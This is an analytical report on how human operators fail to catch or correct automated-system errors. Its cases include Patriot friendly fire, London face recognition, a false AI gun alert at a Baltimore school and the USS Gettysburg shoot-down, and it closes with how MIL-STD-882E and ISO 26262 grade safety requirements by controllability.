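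The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two losses amount to one per 20,500 sorties, and many of those flights may never have come near a Patriot battery. Because there were so few real missiles, the same two errors made up almost a fifth of the engagements. As with the gun-detecting cameras, a system that very rarely mistakes harmless objects for threats can still be wrong in a large share of its decisions to act.

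The Board counts three friendly-fire incidents because it includes a US aircraft's attack on a Patriot battery. The 18 per cent figure does not include that attack.

#### Supervisors without the expertise to supervise

The Army asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how this had happened. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that years of added automation had turned operators into supervisors of a machine, but the Army kept training and assigning them as if they still ran it by hand.

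Designers had paid little attention to which tasks automation left for people, or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include the warnings. Crews practised fixed drills and often had inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervising automation into losing track of the situation and losing skill through lack of practice, and Patriot operators were at risk of both.

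An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of this. For 12 years, the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had declined.

In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the person nominally supervising it has neither the knowledge nor the habit of questioning the machine. He described the general risks in an unpublished paper in 1992. This makes his diagnosis more convincing than one written entirely with hindsight, although he was also arguing for a position he had held for a decade.

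US Central Command, however, concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules, the firing doctrine and the training among the causes.

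These findings are compatible with Hawley's. The crew followed their procedures, which gave them little reason to doubt the symbol, and punishing them would not have changed that. But clearing the crew does not show that the human check worked. An army that assumes operators have control of the system because they followed procedure will probably repeat the error.

Central Command's finding of compliance covers only the Tornado case. After the F/A-18 loss, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and influenced by hindsight. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

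#### Attempts to fix it

The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, responded immediately by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, but if one had, the rule could easily have prevented crews from intercepting it in time.

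The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, and software, displays and training that support it. It accepted that a largely automatic system suits a heavy missile attack, and Hawley agrees that operators who intervene too much in such an attack could be overwhelmed. In a 2013 MIT thesis on the Tornado case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy argued more specifically that crews need another way to identify an aircraft when the main one fails. Without one, even a more sceptical crew would have had little evidence to check the identification against.

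The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

Other crews have been slow to act on contrary evidence. In December 2024, during Houthi missile attacks, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The incident looks more like general confusion than trust in a computer, so it is only weak evidence of automation bias.

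### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch-list. When the software finds a likely match, an officer compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person. Human review should work well here, because the officer can look at the person's face and ask for their name.

Police officers missed many false alerts in early trials of live facial recognition. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the ten trials and analysed 42 matches for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Officers rejected 16 matches as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the people in the accepted matches disappeared into the crowd before anyone could stop them. Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. If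 all 16 rejected matches were false, officers caught 16 of 30 known false alerts, or just over half.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without pressure. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick the right face, if it was there, from a list of candidates chosen by software. Students made errors on more than half the lists, and passport officers who did this kind of work were no more accurate. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so expertise helps, but job experience alone did not provide it.

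The technology has improved a great deal since the earlier trials. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) records 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, when the cameras scanned over three million faces. Ten of the alerts were false, about one for every 315,000 faces. This means 99.5 per cent of alerts were correct, compared with 19 per cent of the 42 matches in those trials.

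In 2019, the police responded to the Essex findings by dividing false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand. That rate is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past a camera, but someone officers have stopped because of an alert needs to know how often alerts are right. Both rates look good in the 2025 figures, and critics who quote the 2019 results as if they described the current system are out of date.

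Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. The police said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but ten cases are too few to show whether there is bias. The figures also come from the police themselves and do not count wanted people who walked past without an alert. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the police in 2023 and found that it recognised about 89 per cent of people on a watch-list at the setting the laboratory recommended.

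Greater accuracy may also weaken the officer's check. At the 2025 rate, an officer would see about 207 correct alerts for every false one, and so would have good reason to trust the next. In February 2024, the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a black anti-knife-crime volunteer. By his account, officers near London Bridge held him for about 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and let him go only after he proved the match wrong with a copy of his passport.

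### Remedies that researchers have tested

Airports have the longest experience of keeping people alert to rare threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the software shows that it was a test. If not, the software shows what they missed. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners immediate feedback and lets managers measure each screener's performance.

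Laboratory work suggests that the principle is sound. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several remedies that failed before finding one that worked. They interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers learnt whether each answer was right. Volunteers then missed fewer rare targets after the bursts, largely because they had become more willing to say a target was present. An airport that copied this method would therefore probably open more harmless bags.

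Results from real checkpoints are less encouraging. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had been inserting artificial images into X-ray scans for years. Testers carried some of the items on their bodies, where the X-ray could not show them, so the result does not indicate how well the artificial images work on their own. Screeners may also learn to recognise these images without getting better at finding real weapons.

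A gun-detection company could similarly add realistic test alerts. If it added two a day to the ten false alerts in the earlier example, about 17 per cent of alerts would show a weapon, and the company would soon notice a reviewer who dismissed everything. In the luggage experiment, people missed 16 per cent of targets when one bag in ten contained one, roughly half the miss rate when one in a hundred did. The software would have to reveal each test before anyone called the police, and a reviewer might still mistake a real gun for a test.

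Mackworth found that half-hour turns prevented most of the decline in attention, as did telling people immediately whether they had caught each signal. Shorter turns need more staff, and feedback is possible only when someone knows the right answer, so on a quiet night it usually requires planting a test alert.

Automation bias is hard to train away. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people checked an aid more thoroughly if it had failed during their training, but some still followed it when it was wrong. Being warned that the aid could fail had less effect than seeing it fail. A second person may add little, since Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone.

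Explaining the machine's reasoning does not reliably help people catch its errors. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people liked these designs less.

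A gun-alert reviewer could use this method by looking at the image without the software's label and writing down what the object is. This would add several seconds to each alert, which is practical with ten alerts a day. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide might be able to use it too, but only if they had something to look at besides the symbol.

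## Getting a correction through after someone has made it

After an operator spots an error and decides to stop the action, five more steps are needed to prevent harm. The operator needs the authority to stop it, or quick access to someone who has that authority. A working link has to carry the order. The machine, or the person running it, has to accept the order, and the action then has to stop. Everyone who received the original alert also has to learn that it was wrong, because any of them may already be acting on it.

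Small weaknesses add up over several steps. If a correction takes five steps, each works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole correction works 77 per cent of the time. Telling everyone is often the hardest part, because the correction can fail at each recipient. If 15 people receive an alert and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of noticing the cancellation, the chance that all of them notice is 46 per cent. Missing the cancellation does no harm if the person also ignores the alert, but a gun alert is meant to make people act.

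### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Fifteen people received the alert that sent armed police to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches security-camera images for guns. The state's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the incident, counted 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner. The school system has put the number at about 7,000.

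When the software flags a possible gun, company staff review the image and forward it if they agree. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the school system's safety staff then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody is supposed to take further action. But IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which describes the complaint in a later lawsuit, reports that the school system had set up the software to notify administrators and police as soon as the company approved an alert, before the safety staff had decided whether to validate it.

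That evening Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a lift home from football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The times below come from school officials, except the dispatch time, which comes from the complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to five school employees and ten people in the police department |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it; the software sends a cancellation notice |
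| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7.21 pm | Police send officers to the school |
| 7.23 pm | Officers arrive, having received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers drew their guns, ordered the boys to their knees and handcuffed them. The complaint describes a search of all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police searched one. They found no weapon. As the officers left, one allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

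The safety staff correctly canceled the alert at least 11 minutes before the principal's call and 17 minutes before the police arrived, so there was enough time to intervene. The principal told investigators that she had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. The principal said she noticed it only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the grounds.

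Once the principal had passed the alert on, cancelling it in Omnilert was no longer enough. The complaint alleges that she sent the resource officer a screenshot, which he forwarded to the police. A cancellation notice sent to the original 15 recipients does not correct what others have learned from a screenshot or a phone call. The message had also become more alarming as it was passed on, changing from a possible gun awaiting review to a report of a person with a weapon. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

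The police department should have known that the alert was false. Ten of the original recipients worked there, and the complaint names a police sergeant among the three people who cancelled it. But nobody told the officers in the cars that it had been cancelled. The students also allege that those officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. The police said that their officers responded appropriately to the information they had. That may be true of the individual officers, but it does not excuse the department, which had better information.

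#### Where the accounts differ

The main dispute is whether the principal knew that the safety staff had cleared the alert. School officials say she did not. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the lawsuit alleges she "overrode" the cancellation, while IBTimes UK describes a narrower allegation, that she did not acknowledge it. Overriding a decision normally means knowing about it, and if she did know, a clearer notice might not have changed anything. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that the school system first said she had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff.

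Accounts of the image also differ. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the picture still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw it when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, and found no sign of racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. He also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a question that an investigation of the software cannot settle.

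#### The alert statistics

The inspector general found that Omnilert has sent staff thousands of alerts since the county bought it in 2023, and that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as a finding that about 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. But an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police, for example if the software detects a security guard's holstered gun. Police might also respond to an alert that turns out to be wrong. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to the system's positive predictive value, and it does not measure how many guns the cameras miss.

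The students' lawyer says that the county has 12 false positives a day. If so, each of the 9,500 cameras produces one about every two years on average. The central safety staff would get plenty of practice at cancelling them, but a principal, who receives alerts from only one school, would get very little, and at Kenwood the principal had the final say.

Better ways to cancel alerts would not stop the false ones that reviewers accept. A few weeks after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

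#### The recommendations and the lawsuit

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Investigators had been told that administrators were trained before the system went live, but could not confirm this because the school system produced no attendance records. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

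The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers, and the claims include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages and a court order barring the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule would have prevented the Kenwood incident, but it would be dangerous if the safety staff cancelled an alert about a real gun. A principal who can see a gun through the office window should call the police whatever the software shows. If she has only the original image, she should have to see that someone has cancelled the alert, and why, before she calls.

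### The USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The principal says she did not see the correction until it was too late. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on American fighters over the Red Sea, a warning came over a voice circuit, but the officers who could have ordered a halt did not do so in time.

The cruiser Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. The Gettysburg shot down one returning F/A-18 and narrowly missed a second. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions.

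Two systems should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly. One was IFF, the automatic challenge and reply that also failed before the Patriot shoot-down of the Tornado. The other was Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. It had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours earlier that night, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several intermittent IFF faults, at least some of which the Navy later found on other ships. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

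The watch then changed in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The new watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). Had they known, they could have discounted the missing replies. Someone had noticed the fault well before the launch, which was in effect a useful correction, but it never reached the people who needed it. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When the fighters appeared on their screens as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

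The ship fired both missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 pm Greenwich time (about 2.25 am in the Red Sea), although TWZ puts the incident shortly before 2 am. The crew of the first fighter, who ejected and survived, had assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them.

At 11.25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a track that the ship had identified as a missile. A radio call to stop shooting followed. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The link worked at least well enough to carry the warning, but nobody with the authority to act on it gave the order.

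#### The point of no return

The last reliable chance to protect the first aircraft came before launch. According to TWZ, the crew of the second fighter saw the first missile explode and then saw another leave the ship. That left less than two minutes to stop the second launch. The cruiser was also targeting a third fighter but never fired at it. An order that took five minutes could have protected only that third aircraft.

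The investigation found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The finding about time is plausible for the hours before the first launch, when someone could have told the new watch about the IFF. It is less convincing for the minute or so between the shots, when the admiral would have had to hear of the error, believe it and get an order to the cruiser.

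The pilot of the second aircraft lit the afterburners and watched the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the aircraft and fell into the sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as about 100 feet.

It is unclear why the missile missed. The Washington Times says that it "deactivated before impact", and in December 2024 Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the ship had switched off its guidance. If the ship did, someone corrected the error after launch, so the point of no return came later than launch. But TWZ and Air Force Times, which both quote the investigation at length, mention no such command. The pilot's manoeuvre or the burnt-out motor may explain the miss instead, in which case the second crew were lucky.

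In US air-defence terminology, an order to cease fire traditionally stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue to their target, while an order to hold fire means the crew should also stop those missiles if they can. An officer who orders "cease fire" instead of "hold fire" after a missile has been launched at the wrong aircraft could therefore prevent further launches but fail to save that aircraft.

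Stopping a missile in flight can itself be a mistake. In a June 2017 test of the SM-3, a different naval missile, a controller wrongly marked the target as friendly and the interceptor destroyed itself, according to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. In a real attack, the same mistake would have let a ballistic missile through.

#### Who should have stopped it

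Investigators mostly blamed the cruiser's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised sailors at several levels for relying too much on the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. Strangely, it does not mention the equipment, although a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, the ship's combat system.

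The training finding helps explain why nobody acted on the warnings. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. People who have barely worked together are probably slower to contradict a cruiser's captain during an attack.

They also had a good reason to hesitate. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and a general cease-fire order could have let a real missile hit a ship with hundreds of people aboard. An order to stop engaging one track would have carried much less risk.

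### When someone attacks the link

Accidents and poor design caused the failures at Kenwood and on the Gettysburg. An enemy can also cut the link deliberately, as Hamas did when it attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. In this case the harm came from failing to act against a real threat.

Israel had completed a new barrier around Gaza in 2021, with a fence, an underground wall, cameras, radar and remotely operated guns. Soldiers in control rooms on nearby bases watched the cameras and could fire the guns. The guns therefore depended on communications equipment to carry video and commands, and on people in the control rooms to respond. Early in the attack, Hamas disabled cameras, communications and guns along the barrier. Its fighters crossed in many places and overran several bases, including Nahal Oz, where soldiers monitored the screens. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and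 took 251 hostages.

Keeping a human in the loop protects people near a fence from a machine's mistakes, but it also made the guns useless once the soldiers could no longer see through the cameras or send commands. A backup radio link would have helped only until the attackers reached the control room.

The Israeli military published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025 and concluded that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians. It had misjudged Hamas's intentions for years, relied too heavily on the barrier and on advance warning from intelligence, and kept too few troops nearby to meet a surprise attack of that size. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, acknowledged its own failure in a summary that March. The loss of the remote stations was therefore only part of the explanation, and it would have mattered less if more soldiers had been close to the fence.

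Some warnings had been ignored even though every link was working. Surviving camera monitors and the families of those killed say that the monitors had reported unusual activity near the fence for months and that their superiors dismissed it. A more robust network would not have solved this problem, because it would have delivered the reports to the same officers.

An operator must be able to tell whether a camera has detected nothing or has stopped working. If each station sends a regular signal to show that it is working, the control room can treat the sudden loss of signals from several neighbouring stations as an alarm. Storms and power cuts would cause some false alarms, and the method works only where outages are rare. Many of the older towers on the US border were out of order in 2024, so an agent there could have inferred very little from one more outage.

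An attacker might also forge a cancellation to make a real alert disappear, so the machine has to check who is giving the order. But each check takes time and may reject a genuine order from an operator who mistypes a password. One solution is to let one operator cancel a single alert but require two people to silence all alerts from a whole stretch of fence.

### What a working correction requires

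#### Cancellations that replace the alert

The Kenwood principal received the alert and its cancellation as two separate texts, and could study the first without seeing the second. A cancellation should appear on the original alert. If the link in the first text had opened a page with the current status across the image, she would have seen "cancelled" however late she opened it, and any screenshot she took at 7.17 would have shown it too. The image should stay available, along with the name of whoever cancelled the alert and their reason, so that someone with new evidence can challenge the decision.

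This works only while people are using the system. Once someone phones the alert in to the police, the dispatcher needs a reference number and a way to check the alert's status. The dispatcher should send cars immediately, because the shooting may be real, and can check while they are on the way. According to the complaint's timing, the Kenwood officers were on their way for about two minutes, enough time to call the safety staff.

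#### An acknowledgement from every recipient

Omnilert says everyone who received the Kenwood alert was notified of the cancellation. This shows that the software sent a message, but not that anybody read it. If each recipient had been required to confirm reading the message, the safety staff would have seen who had not responded, and they had 11 minutes to phone the principal.

With 12 false alerts a day and 15 recipients for each, people would have to confirm 180 cancellations a day, and many would soon do so without reading them. Sending alerts to fewer people would help more. If principals and patrol officers received only alerts that the safety staff had validated, nobody at Kenwood would have had a false alert to pass on. In a real attack, this would delay the warning by up to two minutes if the review took as long as it did that evening. A school could reduce the danger of that delay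 by locking its outer doors at once, which is easy to undo, and waiting for the review before sending in armed officers.

On a warship, the person receiving an order can acknowledge it by repeating it back and naming the track they have stopped engaging. Anyone who gives a warning and hears no reply should repeat it or take it to someone else. The Navy could also let any watch officer who hears that friendly aircraft are under fire suspend engagement of that one track for, say, 30 seconds while others check. An enemy might imitate the warning to gain time, so the rule should apply only to calls on a secure circuit.

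#### Timed tests of the whole path

A test should measure the time from someone's decision to cancel until the last responder has stood down. A test that checked only whether the software sent a notice within seconds would have missed the problem at Kenwood. Testers should compare one of the slowest times, rather than the average, with the intervention window.

Testers should also run drills at inconvenient times. The Kenwood alert came after school hours, when the resource officer had to call the precinct, and the Gettysburg fired soon after a change of watch, while its identification equipment was faulty. Both might have passed a drill held on a weekday morning with everyone at their desks. A more useful drill would take place in the evening or during a handover, with one link switched off and no warning to the people who have to respond.

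Some drills should begin with someone wrongly cancelling an alert about a real threat, so that testers can measure how long it takes to reopen the alert. Otherwise an organisation could improve its results by making every cancellation quick and final, and would discover the problem only when a reviewer dismissed an alert about a real gun.

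## How safety standards ask more of a system nobody can correct

If corrections often come too late, a system has to make fewer errors in the first place. A short formula shows how many fewer:

*harmful errors = machine errors × share the operator fails to stop*

If a system picks 100 wrong targets a year and its operator stops 90 of them, ten do harm. To be as safe without the operator, the system could make only ten such errors a year, a tenth as many. It would have to make half as many errors if the operator had been stopping half of them, and a hundredth as many if the operator had been stopping 99 per cent.

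Real operators may reduce errors by much less than a factor of ten. An operator with the 20-second veto who recognises four in five errors stops about 46 per cent of all errors, so a machine working alone would need an error rate only 1.9 times lower to match the supervised system. Officers in the early London face-recognition trials caught 16 of 30 known false alerts, which gives a factor of about 2.1. Matching these supervised systems without an operator would be easy, but only because they were less safe than they looked.

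The share of errors an operator stops also has to be measured on errors the machine really makes. An operator might stop 90 per cent of the errors in a drill. But if 5 per cent of the machine's real errors look correct to anyone at the display, and the operator stops 90 per cent of the rest, 14.5 per cent get through rather than the 10 per cent in the drill.

False alarms and misses need separate calculations, because operators add errors of their own. In the gun-camera example, reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct alerts, so removing the reviewers would cut the share of weapons missed from 33.5 to 5 per cent. The police would also receive about ten false alerts a day.

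Safety standards in several industries include a version of this trade-off. They differ in how much credit they give the operator and in what the operator must do to receive it.

### The US military's control categories

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, applies to contractors when their contract requires it. The standard warns engineers against relying on failure probabilities for software, because most software serves a single application and has no track record from which to estimate them. In a presentation on the standard, Smith notes that analysts who draw fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident, typically assume the software will fail and set its probability of failure to 1.

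Engineers rate how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, instead of using a probability. The top severity grade, catastrophic, covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. The bottom grade, negligible, covers an injury that causes no lost workday or a loss under $100,000. The two ratings together give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

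| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives a command that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
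| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no safety role | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the developer must do. At index 1, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, and index 3 does not require the code or design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

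Where a failure could kill someone, categories 1 and 2 have the same index, so a system that an operator has time to stop needs as much analysis as one that nobody can stop. Its developer can reach index 2 only if someone or something else has to complete each command and independent backups cover each hazard. This is stricter than the formula, under which any operator who catches some errors would count in the system's favor. The strictness seems sensible, given how many vetoes come too late. One severity grade down, at harms such as a permanent partial disability, losing the chance to intervene changes the index from 2 to the stricter 1.

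#### What the top level requires

*JS-SSA-IG Rev. B* (2018), a guide to the standard from the military services' software safety authorities, lists preferred tasks for each index. Several apply only at index 1, where developers have to walk through the safety-critical code in detail, inspect it for faults, look for code that never runs and check that every variable has a predefined behaviour.

At index 1, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A launcher that fires only if a target is hostile, in range and outside a protected corridor needs one test to show that it fires when all three conditions hold, and three more to show that it does not fire when any one of them fails.

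These tasks suit software that people write as rules. A neural network learns to classify objects from examples, so its code contains few decisions and its behaviour depends almost entirely on a huge set of learnt numbers. Testers could exercise every condition in that code and still know almost nothing about whether the network will mistake an airliner for a missile.

More rigour doesn't fix a bad requirement unless somebody questions it. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A flawless code inspection would only have confirmed that the software applied those criteria correctly. The analysis of requirements, which developers have to do from index 3 upwards, could have shown that the criteria were too broad.

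A programme can also go ahead with the work unfinished. If a developer leaves out tasks at index 1, the programme must record a high risk. The programme manager then either pays for the tasks or prepares a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk. A representative of the system's users must agree, but the standard gives no such role to civilians who might be in the line of fire.

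#### Who counts as a safeguard

Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) say in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* that safety requirements depend on a function's control category, but that engineers have little guidance on choosing it. They propose starting every function in category 1 and moving it only when its design meets the description of a less autonomous category. They also require independent controllers to use different data, decide and act separately, and have separate origins, so that the controllers don't fail together.

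Patriot's standby rule, which commanders introduced after the loss of the Tornado, shows why independence matters. The rule resembles category 3 because a person had to complete the command, but it would probably fail Tran and colleagues' test because the people involved used similar radars and software. An engineer who accepted it as an independent check could have relaxed the index from 1 to 2 and skipped the code analysis, relying on a safeguard that did not save the F/A-18.

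The guide's definition of a "control entity" includes software, so the safeguard can be a separate automatic monitor that intervenes where people are too slow.

The standard sets no minimum time for an intervention, and its 2012 wording on time appears to be reversed. For software that displays a warning, the definition of category 2 assumes that the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. The drafters almost certainly meant that the time required does not exceed the time available, and Tran and colleagues describe a period long enough for someone to intervene.

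Elsewhere, the standard ranks procedures and training as the last way to reduce risk. Developers should first try to eliminate a hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add engineered safety features, and then warnings. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Teaching Patriot crews to question the display was worth doing, but as training it ranks last among these measures.

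#### Changes since 2012

A commercial standards catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with a first set of changes, as the active version. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the changes add a definition of civilian harm, covering deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property from military operations during hostilities. The aim was to bring certain features into safety reviews of future weapons, including a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. With that feature, an operator who spots an error after launch can still abort the weapon up to some point in its flight.

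A larger revision is less certain. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would write a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

Even the amended standard deals mainly with harm from wrong engagements, rather than harm from attacks the system fails to stop. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Deaths from an enemy missile are intentional, so engineers would probably treat a failure to stop one as poor performance and leave it out of the safety analysis. A developer who worked only from that analysis could then reduce wrong engagements by making the system slower to fire, and any resulting deaths from missed missiles would be reported elsewhere.

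### Controllability in road vehicles

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says that the military standard, MIL-STD-882E, offers little detail on which measures suit which level of risk, and proposes that military engineers borrow from the car industry's ISO 26262. That international standard, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

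Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 for light injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and measures how likely the driver or other people on the road are to avoid harm after the failure.

The standard combines the ratings in a table that works like a sum. A total of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

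A power-steering fault that turns the wheel at motorway speed could kill (S3), and cars spend a lot of time on motorways (E4). The required safety level then depends on how hard the motor pulls.

| Steering fault | Controllability | Share of people who avoid harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak pull that nearly any driver can resist | C1 | At least 99% | B |
| A stronger pull that most drivers can resist | C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
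| A pull that many drivers cannot resist | C3 | Less than 90% | D |

The third column shows the ten-times argument. At C1, at most one failure in 100 ends in harm, at C2 at most one in ten, and at C3 possibly all of them. The limit for dangerous random hardware failures is one in ten million hours at levels B and C, and one in 100 million hours at level D. Moving from B to D therefore raises the maximum share of failures that end in harm 100-fold, while the hardware limit tightens only tenfold. Stricter design and testing methods should close some of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

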